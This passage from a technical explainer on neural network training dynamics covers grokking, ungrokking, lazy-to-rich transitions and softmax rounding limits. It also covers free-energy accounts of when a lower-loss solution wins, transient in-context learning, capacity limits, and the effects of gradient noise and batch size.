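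Near the critical size, the two circuits should need about the same weight norm, and a network might end up with a mixture of them and middling test accuracy. The researchers looked for this *semi-grokking* by training 200 networks from scratch on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs. At least six clearly ended that way, including one with a test accuracy of 83%. Many others paused at a middling accuracy before generalising fully. One run with 1,532 pairs reached 55% after 8 million epochs, stayed there for another 10 million and then jumped to 100% as its weight norm suddenly dropped. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking with 20% of the pairs, about 2,550, but they stopped after 40,000 epochs, so their networks may have needed more time.

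Ungrokking is the most convincing evidence for the theory, because the data changes only by losing examples. The critical size is less clear-cut than the theory suggests. A network trained from scratch on about 2,000 pairs and a grokked network that continued training on 800 to 1,000 could end up with the same test accuracy of 70%. In a related check, networks that started from the generalising solution always reached a lower training loss than networks that started from random weights, so a better solution existed that the runs from scratch did not reach. Between roughly 1,000 and 2,000 pairs, the solution a network ends up with seems to depend on where it started as well as on which circuit is more efficient.

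### Grokking without weight decay

Power and colleagues' most dramatic run took nearly a million steps and used no weight decay. Varma and colleagues therefore admit that their explanation is incomplete. They suggest that something else, such as gradient descent's tendency toward maximum-margin solutions, also favours efficient circuits. Other researchers have looked for different causes of the delay.

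#### From lazy to rich training

In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) attribute the delay to slow feature learning. In *lazy* training, a network's output changes a lot while its features hardly change, so it behaves like a linear model with a fixed neural tangent kernel. In *rich* training, the features adapt to the task. A network that starts out lazy can fit its training data using its random initial features, which generalise badly, and learn better ones only later.

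The main example is a network that has to learn the square of one hidden combination of $D$ inputs. A lazy network needs on the order of $D^2$ examples, but one that learns features needs only a number roughly proportional to $D$. Grokking appeared when the number of training examples was between these two amounts. It appeared under plain gradient descent with no weight decay, and the weight norm grew throughout training. A small network trained on modular addition with a squared-error loss behaved the same way.

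They could also control the delay by multiplying the network's output by a constant, with a larger constant making training lazier. Reducing the constant made grokking disappear in the transformer of Nanda and colleagues without changing the initial weight norm, which is strong evidence that the delay comes from laziness. *Omnigrok* (2022) had earlier extended grokking to handwritten digits and film reviews, and attributed it to weights that start too large and take a long time to shrink into a favourable range. Large initial weights also make a network lazy, and their size may matter only for that reason.

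The features that a network learns late in training can be shortcuts rather than the intended ones. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, trained a network on 500 pictures of aeroplanes and 53 of trucks, each with a small star in the corner whose colour indicated the class. Once the network had fitted the training pictures, its test accuracy was about 80%. With further training it learned to use the star, and its test accuracy rose to 99.38%. This late rise counts as grokking by the usual definition.

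#### A proof of the sharp switch

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, combined laziness with weight decay and proved when the switch happens. Suppose that the initial weights have a large scale $s$ and the decay coefficient $\lambda$ is small. Large weights amplify small changes, so the network can fit the data while the direction of its weights barely moves. Weight decay then shrinks the weights in proportion to $e^{-\lambda t}$. The lazy solution survives until their scale has fallen to about 1, which happens at time

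$$t = \frac{\ln s}{\lambda}.$$

After that, small changes in direction can no longer fit the data, and the network moves toward a solution that needs only small weights. As $s$ grows, the switch takes up a vanishing fraction of training time, which would explain why it looks sudden.

For $s = 100$ and $\lambda = 10^{-4}$, the formula gives 46,000 units of time. Increasing the decay tenfold cuts this to 4,600, while increasing the initial scale tenfold raises it only to 69,000. Lyu and colleagues tested the idea on a 97 by 97 multiplication table with 5% of its entries visible. The model fitted the visible entries in about 10 steps and recovered the rest after about a million. The formula gives about 230,000 steps for their settings, which is too low by a factor of about four. The timings of Nanda and colleagues fit the dependence on decay quite well, since decay times epochs is between 5,000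 and 10,000 for all three strengths. The proof requires smooth networks and does not guarantee that the late solution has the smallest possible weights. On other data, the same switch to a late solution makes a network worse.

*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes the same two stages geometrically, as a fast approach to the set of weights that fit the data and then a slow drift within that set.

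#### The limits of the softmax

These accounts don't explain why networks trained with cross-entropy so often fail to grok without weight decay. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) traces this to rounding errors. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number smaller than about $10^{-7}$ to 1 gives exactly 1. Once the right answer's logit leads all the others by about 16, its computed probability is therefore exactly 1 and the loss exactly 0. The gradient for the right answer disappears, and learning stops. In 64-bit arithmetic the necessary lead is about 36.

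Networks reach this limit because, after they have fitted the data, most of each gradient step scales up the logits, which lowers the loss without changing any answers. Prieto and colleagues trained networks without weight decay on datasets of intermediate size and saw test accuracy start to rise and then stop just as the rounding errors set in. With 64-bit precision this happened later, and accuracy rose further. When they replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows only linearly for positive logits, networks that had been stuck at chance grokked without weight decay, and their weight norm rose substantially as they did. An optimiser that removes the scaling part of each step made the networks generalise almost without delay.

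This reconciles results that seem to conflict. Kumar and colleagues trained with squared error, which has no softmax to break down, so their networks could grok without weight decay. Power and colleagues used cross-entropy but trained on half of the table, and with more data a network can generalise before rounding errors stop it. Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% of the table and saw no grokking without regularisation.

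The rival accounts explain the delay better than they explain which circuit the network ends up using. Comparing efficiencies predicts ungrokking, but a lazy start or a numerical limit does not, because the network already has good features when ungrokking begins. However, efficiency alone does not explain why changing the output scale removes the delay. A rising weight norm rules out the simple idea that grokking happens because the weights shrink, but it does not rule out the efficiency account, because efficiency is a ratio and can improve while the norm grows. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still describes the causal role of the weight norm as unclear.

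### Tests from 2026

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, measured how long grokking took across 384 configurations of a network with two hidden layers, trained on modular arithmetic. The fitted time is proportional to

$$H^{-0.27}\, D^{-2.04}\, \eta^{-0.50}\, \lambda^{-0.64},$$

where $H$ is the network's width, $D$ the amount of data, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\lambda$ the weight decay. Doubling the data makes grokking about four times as fast. With a tenth of the decay it takes 4.4 times as long, which is less than the tenfold increase in the formula of Lyu and colleagues. The fit explains 73% of the variance, and it probably fails close to the smallest workable datasets. There, the 40–50% per percentage point that Power and colleagues found on their permutation table corresponds to an exponent of roughly 10 instead of 2.

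*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) tested whether grokking sets in at the model size where memorising and generalising take equally long. In its weight-decay experiments, only 19 of 42 combinations of modulus and decay strength gave usable results. Knowing where the two times cross did not improve predictions based on modulus and decay strength alone ($p = 0.504$). These results are at best weak support for treating grokking as a simple race between memorising and generalising. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) cites experiments by Manir and Rupa in which regularisation and the optimiser mattered more than the architecture.

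### Weighing a gap against the penalty

With weight decay, a loss gap counts only in comparison with the difference in penalties. Suppose that the intended solution's loss is lower by $g$ but its squared norm is larger by $\Delta N^2$. It has the lower total objective only if

$$g > \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\Delta N^2.$$

The table uses the gaps for backgrounds that predict the label correctly 99% and 99.9% of the time. The extra squared norm needed to detect the animal is 500, a value chosen for illustration.

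| Decay coefficient $\alpha$ | Extra penalty (nats) | Favoured at a gap of 0.056 | Favoured at a gap of 0.0079 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.0025 | Animal | Animal |
| 0.0001 | 0.025 | Animal | Background |
| 0.001 | 0.25 | Background | Background |

Whether the same gap in training loss decides which solution the network learns can therefore depend on the decay coefficient. Extreme decay prevents the network from keeping any solution. In the modular-addition experiments of Lyu and colleagues, training accuracy eventually collapsed when the decay was too strong.

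This calculation applies only when the loss gap has a fixed size, as when a shortcut cannot fit the counterexamples. When both solutions can fit all the data, as in grokking, a larger weight-decay coefficient increases the penalty on both circuits but does not change which penalty is smaller. That is why the coefficient dropped out of the worked example and why the ungrokking curves overlapped. In this case the coefficient mainly determines how long the change takes.

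One result may not fit this pattern. With a modulus of 53, where 30% of the pairs is only about 840, the networks of Nanda and colleagues never generalised at a decay of 1 but did grok at a decay of 5. They suspect that so few pairs can be memorised with small weights, and that only strong decay then favours the general solution. The reasoning of Varma and colleagues implies that stronger decay should only have sped up a change that would have happened anyway. Much longer runs at a decay of 1 would show which explanation is right. These decay values are not values of $\alpha$, because the optimiser, AdamW, shrinks the weights in a separate operation. At the learning rate used, a decay of 1 removes 0.1% of every weight per step.

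## How a small gap adds up over a long training run

With weight decay, longer training does not increase a loss gap relative to the penalty, whose size is fixed. Bayesian sampling, described earlier as a model of where training ends up, uses the loss summed over all examples, so the gap grows relative to the penalty as the number of examples increases. A difference of 0.01 nats per example adds up to 10 nats after 1,000 examples and 100 nats after 10,000.

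If one solution's loss is lower than another's by 0.01 nats per example, each example multiplies the odds in its favour by about 1.01. After a thousand examples, the odds have grown by a factor of about 22,000, so a solution that starts at a disadvantage of a million to one catches up after about 1,400 examples. If that disadvantage stayed fixed, enough data would favour the solution with the lower loss, however small the gap. For a complex solution, the disadvantage also grows with the data, but much more slowly than the advantage from lower loss.

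### Evidence against complexity

A Bayesian learner assigns probability to whole regions of weight settings. After $n$ examples, a setting whose average loss is more than about $1/n$ above the minimum has a summed loss more than about 1 nat higher, so it gets much less probability than the minimum itself. What counts is therefore the volume of settings whose excess loss is below roughly $1/n$. Near a solution, the volume of settings with an excess loss below $\epsilon$ shrinks approximately as

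$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the *learning coefficient*. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) defines it for the neighbourhood of a single solution, so two solutions of the same network can have different values. If the loss rises with the square of the distance along one weight, the weight's allowed range is proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, and the weight adds 1/2 to $\lambda$. If the loss rises with the fourth power, the weight adds 1/4, and a weight with no effect on the loss adds nothing. In simple cases, $\lambda$ is half the number of weights that have to be set precisely.

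Setting $\epsilon$ to $1/n$ gives a volume of about $n^{-\lambda}$, and minus the logarithm of that is $\lambda \ln n$. This is the price of complexity in a formula by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, which *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) gives as

$$F_n = n L_n + \lambda \ln n - (m-1)\ln\ln n + R_n.$$

The *free energy* $F_n$ of a region is minus the logarithm of its probability, up to a constant shared by all regions, so regions with lower free energy are more probable. $L_n$ is the average loss at the best weights in the region. The *multiplicity* $m$ is a whole number that adds a small correction, and the remainder $R_n$ does not keep growing with $n$.

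Suppose that a complex solution has a loss lower by $\Delta L$ and a learning coefficient higher by $\Delta\lambda$. Ignoring the last two terms, it has the lower free energy when $n\,\Delta L$ exceeds $\Delta\lambda \ln n$, or

$$\frac{\ln n}{n} < \frac{\Delta L}{\Delta\lambda}.$$

The left side shrinks toward zero as $n$ grows, so the complex solution eventually wins, however small its loss advantage. The table shows how many examples this takes. A complexity gap of 50 corresponds to 100 extra weights that each need a precise value.

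| Loss gap (nats) | Examples needed, complexity gap 50 | Examples needed, complexity gap 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4,200 | 55,000 |
| 0.056 | 8,000 | 103,000 |
| 0.01 | 55,000 | 670,000 |
| 0.0079 | 71,000 | 865,000 |
| 0.001 | 670,000 | 7.9 million |

Reducing the gap from 0.01 to 0.001 multiplies the number of examples by about 12. In the compression theory of Marty and colleagues, the penalty for complexity does not grow, so the factor is exactly 10.

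The switch is also abrupt. With a loss gap of 0.01 and a complexity gap of 50, the odds are even at just under 55,000 examples, and another 1,000 examples make them about 9,000 to one in favor of the lower-loss solution. A Bayesian learner would therefore strongly favor one solution or the other for almost all of training.

### An ability that fades

Transformers can learn a task from examples in their input without changing their weights, which is called *in-context learning*. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) found in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* that this ability can appear during training and then disappear, apparently because of a very small loss gap.

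Their networks saw eight labelled pictures of handwritten characters and had to label a ninth. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so a network could find a match and copy its label. Each of the 1,600 characters kept the same label throughout training, so a network could also memorise the labels and ignore the other eight pictures. To see which method a network used, the researchers relabelled the characters at random in test sequences, so that only copying would work.

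Copying emerged first, then faded over runs of up to 50 million steps while the training loss kept falling. Chan and colleagues had earlier used the same settings but stopped after 500,000 steps and saw no sign of fading. Copying and memorising can both label every training sequence correctly, so any difference in loss must come from how much probability each gives the correct label. Singh and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that a network's attention never matches pictures perfectly, which would leave copying with a slightly higher loss however long training lasts. They also found that copying faded more slowly with more characters, perhaps because each one then appears less often and takes longer to memorise.

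A moderate penalty on the squared weights (weight decay) stopped the fading, at least for the length of the training runs. This fits the difference between weight decay, which keeps its full strength, and a fixed preference for small weights in the Bayesian calculation, which matters less with every new example.

### Regression with a limited set of tasks

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which the loss gap has a known source and an adjustable size. Each training sequence consists of pairs $(x, y)$, where $x$ is a list of eight random numbers and $y$ is a weighted sum of them plus noise. The eight hidden weights $w$ stay the same within a sequence, and the network has to predict each $y$ from its $x$ and the pairs before it. The whole training run uses only $M$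 different sets of hidden weights, called tasks.

One good solution is *ridge regression*, which estimates the hidden weights from the pairs seen so far:

$$\hat w = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y.$$

Here $X$ contains the inputs, $y$ the targets, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. This works for any task, including new ones. The other solution memorises the $M$ training tasks and averages them according to how well each explains the pairs:

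$$\hat w = \sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m w_m, \qquad p_m \propto \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w_m \cdot x_j)^2\Big).$$

The memorising solution has the lowest possible loss on the training tasks for every finite $M$. Its advantage is largest early in a sequence, when ridge regression has too few pairs to determine eight unknown numbers but the memorising solution only has to identify which of, say, 64 training tasks produced the pairs. As $M$ grows, the training tasks cover the possible tasks more densely, and the gap in loss shrinks toward zero.

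This reverses the situation in the cow pictures. Here the solution that generalises is easier, except when there are very few tasks to memorise, but its training loss is higher. If a small gap in loss adds up over a long run, the network ends up with the solution that fails on new tasks.

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer with 2.65 million weights at many values of $M$, the number of tasks. Each run lasted 150,000 steps, with 1,024 new sequences per step. The network ended close to the memorising solution with up to 128 tasks, close to ridge regression with 362 or more, and somewhere between the two with 182 or 256.

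With 16 to 128 training tasks, the network passed through a ridge phase. Its loss on new tasks fell toward that of ridge regression, then rose again as it specialised in the training tasks. The more tasks there were, the closer it came to ridge regression before moving away.

| Tasks $M$ | Step with the lowest loss on new tasks | Solution at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 | Memorising |
| 64 | 9,200 | Memorising |
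| 128 | 14,700 | Memorising |
| 256 | 29,700 | In between |
| 362 | 28,300 | Ridge |
| 1,024 | 145,300 | Ridge |

The free-energy formula suggests an explanation. With very few tasks, memorising them is both simpler and more accurate than ridge regression, so the network memorises them without learning ridge regression first. With more tasks, memorising becomes more complex and its advantage in loss shrinks, so the network learns ridge regression first and memorises later. With many tasks, the switch to memorising would come so late that the run ends before it happens. All these runs of the main network started from the same initial weights, so they do not show how much the turning points vary between seeds.

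### Measuring the complexity of a trained network

To check this explanation, Carroll and colleagues had to estimate the learning coefficient of their networks. They started from the trained weights $w^*$ and let them wander under a noisy form of gradient descent, with a weak pull back toward $w^*$. The estimate is

$$\hat\lambda = b\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L(w)] - L(w^*)\big),$$

where the expectation is the average loss along the way, and a larger $b$ means less noise. If the loss rises with the square of the distance along some weight, the noise adds on average $1/(2b)$ to the loss through that weight, so the weight adds 1/2 to the estimate. Weights that can move freely add nothing. Carroll and colleagues set $b$ to 30 and ran eight such walks of 4,000 steps for each network, discarding the first 2,500 steps.

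The estimates mostly fit the explanation. The complexity of the memorising networks rose with $M$ and exceeded that of ridge regression at about the number of tasks where the temporary ridge phase began. The calculated loss gap between the two ideal solutions shrank as $M$ grew. Unexpectedly, the complexity of the memorising networks stopped rising above 32 tasks, possibly because these networks only approximated the memorising solution.

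This method works only for solutions that a network has learned. No network memorised with more than 362 tasks, so there is no estimate for the memorising solution in that range. The measurements support the direction of the trade-off but cannot be used to predict when the switch should occur.

The formula also seems to predict the switch to memorising far too early if every training sequence counts as one example. By the end of training, the networks had seen 153.6 million sequences, for which $\ln n/n$ is about $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$. Under the formula, even with a complexity gap of 1,000, a loss gap of 0.00012 nats per sequence would have been enough for memorising to win. Gradient descent probably learns much less from each sequence than a Bayesian learner would.

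### A formula for the time of the switch

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, included this inefficiency in their formula. They studied three kinds of task: predicting the next ball drawn from one of $M$ urns, linear regression as above, and labelling a noisy item that also appears among the labelled items in its sequence. In each case, a network can memorise the training tasks or use a general method that also works on new ones. After $N$ training steps, the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising is

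$$\eta = \gamma\, N^{1-\alpha}\, \Delta L - C, \qquad C = \ln 2\,\big(K_{\text{mem}}^{\beta} - K_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\big).$$

$\Delta L$ is the difference in average loss. $K_{\text{mem}}$ and $K_{\text{gen}}$ are the complexities of the two methods. Each is estimated as the size of the smallest file that any of four compression programs produces from the method's program code and stored data. $C$ does not grow with training, unlike the complexity penalty in Watanabe's formula.

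Wurgaft and colleagues fit the three remaining numbers to the networks' behaviour. $\gamma$ sets how strongly the loss counts, $\beta$ how strongly complexity counts, and $\alpha$ how quickly the value of further training declines. They assume that a network's loss approaches its final value as $N^{-\alpha}$. Adding up terms of this size over $N$ steps gives a total proportional to $N^{1-\alpha}$, which they use as the effective number of examples.

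The formula treats the network's prediction as an average of the two methods' predictions, weighted by the odds. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted it separately to 72 sets of 11 training runs, using 80% of the combinations of $M$ and $N$ and keeping the rest to check the fit. They compared the results with the networks' predictions and with the networks' relative distance from the two methods, which is 0 for a network that matches the general method and 1 for one that matches memorising.

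| Setting | Match with the networks' predictions | Correlation with relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | $R^2$ of 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Classification | Agreement of 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Balls and urns | Rank correlation of 0.97 | 0.99 |

The formula fits each set of runs very well with three fitted numbers, and leaving out any of them made the fit worse. Without $\alpha$, the formula predicted that networks would start memorising much too early. The figures somewhat overstate how well the formula works, because most combinations lie well within one phase or the other, where the network closely matches a single method. In three of the classification sets, Wurgaft and colleagues also had to adjust the complexity estimates, multiplying the size of the general method's code by five to get a good fit.

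The odds are even when $\eta$ is zero, which gives the time of the switch:

$$N^* = \left[\frac{C}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.5, the exponent is 2, so halving the loss gap makes the switch take four times as long. If a gap of 0.01 leads to a switch after 50,000 steps, a gap of 0.005 needs 200,000 steps and a gap of 0.001 needs 5 million. With an $\alpha$ of 0.75, halving the gap would multiply the time by 16. Shrinking the gap delays the switch much more under this formula than under Watanabe's, where halving the gap slightly more than doubles the data needed.

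Adding tasks delays the switch because it both shrinks the gap and makes memorising more complex. In the urn task, the time of the switch grew faster than linearly with the number of tasks, as predicted. Wurgaft and colleagues extended these runs to 2 million steps for 256 urns and 10 million for 512, and the last two switches they observed came even later than the formula predicts. Larger networks memorised more readily, and the fitted $\beta$ fell as they became wider, which means complexity counted for less.

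### Does the lower-loss solution always win in the end?

Both formulas predict that a network will eventually memorise whenever memorising has the lower loss. Yet Carroll and colleagues found that their networks trained on 362 or more tasks were still close to ridge regression when training ended. They list four possible reasons: too little training, limited capacity, a reduced ability to change, and a real difference between gradient descent and Bayesian learning.

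Too little training is the simplest explanation, but there is evidence against it. Raventós and colleagues found a similar threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks for a small transformer, and quadrupling the length of training to 2 million steps did not move it. With up to about 1,000 tasks, the network's predictions came closest to ridge regression at a step roughly proportional to $M^{0.47}$, where $M$ is the number of tasks, so doubling the number of tasks delayed that point by about 39%. With more tasks, the predictions kept getting closer to ridge regression until the end of the run, long after they would have started moving away under this trend. Too little training could explain this only if the delay increased very suddenly, which is possible because $N^*$ grows without limit as the loss gap approaches zero.

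Wurgaft and colleagues dispute the claim that networks above the threshold only move toward ridge regression. In their regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the predictions moved closer to both ridge regression and memorising throughout training, but faster toward memorising. Raventós and colleagues had relied on the distance to ridge regression, which shrinks whether or not the network is also moving toward memorising. A slow drift toward memorising suggests the networks might switch to it after much longer training.

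With a constant learning rate, the drift toward memorisation in some of Wurgaft and colleagues' runs levelled off well before the network had fully memorised the tasks. Gradually lowering the learning rate brought some runs closer, but the effect was fragile. In one regression setting, it worked when the learning rate was raised over the first 500 steps and failed when it was raised over the first 5,000.

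#### Limits of capacity

These calculations use the loss gap between two ideal methods. If a network is too small to implement the memorising method accurately, its best approximation may have a higher loss than ridge regression, in which case memorising has no advantage to add up over training. *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) applies the same idea to networks that generate data by removing noise. It proposes predicting whether such a network memorises by comparing the training loss of the general solution with that of a solution that stores only as many examples as the network has room for.

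Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, provide the best evidence for a capacity limit. They trained small transformers on sequences from $K$ different *Markov chains*, random processes in which the next of ten states depends only on the current one. A network can count which state tends to follow which within the sequence, or identify the chain and recall its memorised probabilities. With between about 94 and 7,000 chains, networks first learned the general method and later began to memorise. The delay between the two grew as

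$$\Delta t \propto (K_2^* - K)^{-2}, \qquad K_2^* \approx 7{,}000.$$

Going from 3,500 to 6,300 chains therefore multiplies the delay by 25, and at 7,000 the delay becomes infinite. The fraction of chains that the networks had memorised gave about the same limit. Finite runs cannot prove that a delay is infinite, and Gibson and colleagues note that the training loss was still falling slowly.

Capacity is a less obvious explanation for Carroll and colleagues' much lower threshold. To memorise 256 tasks, their network must store 2,048 numbers, less than a thousandth of its number of weights, although it also needs circuits to compare the tasks. Smaller versions of the network had only slightly lower thresholds. With up to about 16,000 tasks, Raventós and colleagues' main network, which had eight narrower layers instead of two, kept moving toward memorising as it trained on more data. But making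 their small network wider or deeper raised its threshold, so capacity plays some part.

#### A closing window

A network may also become less able to change as training continues. In Carroll and colleagues' runs, the estimated complexity of all the networks fell late in training, very roughly when those near the threshold would have had to shift toward memorising. Earlier work on a similar transformer found that many weights in some of its parts shrank almost to zero during such a fall. This could make new circuits harder to build, but the only evidence that it did so here is the rough match in timing.

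Ali (2026), in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, found a short decisive period in a different task, in which transformers either learned to combine rules or memorised. Applying weight decay during a single quarter of training worked as well as applying it throughout, with accuracies of 0.93 and 0.91 on unfamiliar combinations. Shifting the start of the weight-decay window by 100 steps could raise the average accuracy from 0.15 to 0.61. A loss gap that favours a solution only after such a decisive period has ended might have little effect. But in the ungrokking experiments of Varma and colleagues, networks that had fully learned the general circuit for modular addition still switched to memorising when the training set shrank.

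### Why gradient descent need not follow the Bayesian posterior

The *posterior* is the probability distribution over weights that a Bayesian learner has after seeing the data. It takes every region of weight space into account at once, wherever training began. Gradient descent moves a single set of weights in small steps, so it can reach a better region only if a path leads there. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the free-energy account as verified for Bayesian learning in small models, but its connection to the stages of ordinary training as only a conjecture.

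*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) attributes the difference to the order in which two limits are taken: infinite training time and zero noise. If gradient descent includes any random noise, a long enough run will cross every barrier and visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Reducing the noise to zero after that leaves the network in the best region. If the noise is zero from the start, a network that reaches a local minimum stays there, however long training lasts. Real training has some noise but a limited number of steps, so it can fall anywhere between these extremes.

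Under the idealised noise conditions described earlier, minibatch noise makes training sample from a version of the posterior. According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), the temperature of this posterior depends on the learning rate, batch size and amount of data. Noise can also favour simple solutions more directly. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) shows that noisy gradient descent among equally good solutions is pulled toward regions where more directions are flat. But few and many tasks can lead to different results even without noise. In the simplified model in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), which is trained without noise, the loss on new tasks rises during training when there are 10 training tasks and falls steadily when there are 100.

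In the free-energy formula, $n$ is the number of training examples, not training steps. Carroll and colleagues used new sequences in every batch, so $n$ grew with each step. If a network instead makes repeated passes over the same 10,000 pictures, $n$ stays at 10,000. With a loss gap of 0.056 nats and a complexity gap of 500, the posterior needs about 103,000 different pictures to favor the lower-loss solution, and showing the network 10,000 pictures eleven times doesn't meet that requirement. Longer training can bring the network closer to the posterior for those pictures but does not change the posterior. Accumulating evidence therefore cannot explain grokking, which happens on a fixed dataset.

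In Gibson and colleagues' experiments, networks trained on fewer than about 94 chains memorised and never learned the general method. They explain this as a race between the memorising circuit and the general one, in which the network gives more weight to whichever currently predicts better. The circuit that falls behind then receives a smaller gradient, as in gradient starvation, so an early lead can decide the outcome even if the other circuit would eventually have predicted better.

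They tested this by changing only how fast networks learned each solution. Slowing learning of the general circuit roughly doubled the number of chains at which networks began to learn it, and speeding up memorisation by giving the network each chain's identity raised that number about tenfold. When they trained 64 networks on 94 chains with different seeds, some learned the general circuit early and others had not learned it after 50,000 steps. All 64 had the same architecture and chains, so the loss gap between the ideal solutions was the same in every run.

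## Gradient noise, batch size and the choice of optimiser

The loss gap is an average over all the training data, but each step of minibatch training uses only a few examples. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the examples are counterexamples, the probability that a batch of $B$ examples contains none of them is $(1-\varepsilon)^B$.

| Counterexamples | Batch size | Batches with none | Average steps until a batch has one |
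|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 32 | 72% | 3.6 |
| 1% | 256 | 8% | 1.1 |
| 0.1% | 32 | 97% | 32 |
| 0.1% | 256 | 77% | 4.4 |
| 0.01% | 32 | 99.7% | 313 |

A large batch is more likely to contain a counterexample, but each counterexample affects the step less, because the step uses the batch's average gradient. Over many small steps the two effects cancel, so the average update to the weights is the same for any batch size.

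When a network trained on the cow pictures with 1% counterexamples relies on the background with 99% confidence, a batch of 32 ordinary pictures strengthens the background pathway by 0.01, measured in average error. If one of the 32 is instead a cow on sand, the batch weakens that pathway by 0.021. Both batches strengthen the animal pathway, the first by 0.01 and the second by 0.041. Over time, the changes to the background pathway cancel out and only the animal pathway gets stronger.

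How long this takes to show depends on how much the examples differ. Suppose that the difference in loss between two solutions has an average of $g$ and a standard deviation of $s$ across examples. The average over $n$ examples then has a standard error of $s/\sqrt n$, and the gap reaches two standard errors when

$$n = \left(\frac{2s}{g}\right)^2.$$

With $s = 1$ nat, a gap of 0.056 takes about 1,300 examples, or 40 batches of 32. A gap of 0.0079 takes about 64,000 examples, or 2,000 batches. Halving the spread $s$ reduces the number of examples needed as much as doubling the gap does.

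A rare signal accumulates only if nothing erases it before it next appears. The intuition in johnswentworth (2021), *SGD's Bias*, is that training keeps structures that always help and loses those that help only sometimes, during the periods when they don't help. Weight decay can cause this loss. In the modular-addition networks of Nanda and colleagues, it removed 0.1% of every weight per step. At that rate, a weight that only counterexamples strengthen loses 3% of its size if they are 32 steps apart. If one example in 100,000 is a counterexample, the gap is about 3,100 steps and the weight loses 96%. Gradients from other examples can also weaken it. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* cites a finding by Toneva and colleagues that networks repeatedly forget and relearn some difficult examples. An animal detector is less likely to be lost this way than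 a memorised exception, because it also slightly lowers the loss on ordinary pictures.

### Effective temperature

Noise also affects where training comes to rest. Because it keeps the weights wandering, a wide region can hold them more easily than a narrow one, even if its loss is slightly higher. Physicists describe this kind of trade-off with the free energy

$$F = U - TS.$$

Here $U$ is the average training loss and $T$ is a *temperature* that stands for the strength of the noise. The *entropy* $S$ is roughly the logarithm of the volume through which the weights wander. Watanabe's formula makes a similar trade, but there the amount of data sets the exchange rate. A narrow region has the lower free energy only if its loss advantage is large enough:

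$$\Delta L > T\,\Delta S.$$

A common approximation makes $T$ proportional to $\eta/B$, the learning rate divided by the batch size. Suppose $T$ equals $\eta/B$ and the wide region is twice as wide in each of 100 directions. The entropy difference is then $100 \ln 2$, or about 69.

| Learning rate | Batch size | Gap needed (nats) | Favoured at a gap of 0.056 | Favoured at a gap of 0.0079 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
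| 0.1 | 32 | 0.217 | Wide | Wide |
| 0.1 | 128 | 0.054 | Narrow, barely | Wide |
| 0.01 | 32 | 0.022 | Narrow | Wide |
| 0.01 | 128 | 0.0054 | Narrow | Narrow |

The definition of temperature is not settled. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics of an Ideal Gas?* (2025) lists several, including one based on how fast individual weights move. In *Energy-entropy competition and the effectiveness of stochastic gradient descent in machine learning* (2018), the temperature is the scarcity of data, and wide but shallow minima can be best when data are scarce. That paper also mentions an objection to arguments from the width of minima, that rescaling a network's weights can make a wide minimum arbitrarily narrow.

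In *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025) tested the idea by training two sizes of network on small photographs for 1.6 million steps at various fixed learning rates. They measured the final loss and estimated the entropy from the distances between 1,000 successive weight settings. For each learning rate, they looked for a temperature at which the observed loss and entropy gave the lowest free energy. For the smaller network, which could not fit all its training data, such a temperature existed across a broad range of learning rates and rose with the learning rate.

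The larger network behaved the same way at moderate learning rates. At low ones, its temperature fell toward zero and the training loss kept falling. If a network can fit every example, each example's gradient is zero at the minimum, so the noise is zero too. Sadrtdinov and colleagues illustrate this with great circles on a sphere, where each circle represents a training example and any point on it fits that example perfectly. Two great circles always cross, so training on two examples can end at a crossing, but three generally have no point in common, so training on three keeps moving between them.

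The formula $\eta/B$ fails for a network that has memorised its exceptions and trains at a low learning rate, because little noise remains to move it to another solution. The experiments used plain gradient descent at a single batch size. They also measured how far the weights fluctuate around one point, which is weak evidence about which of two distant regions training will reach.

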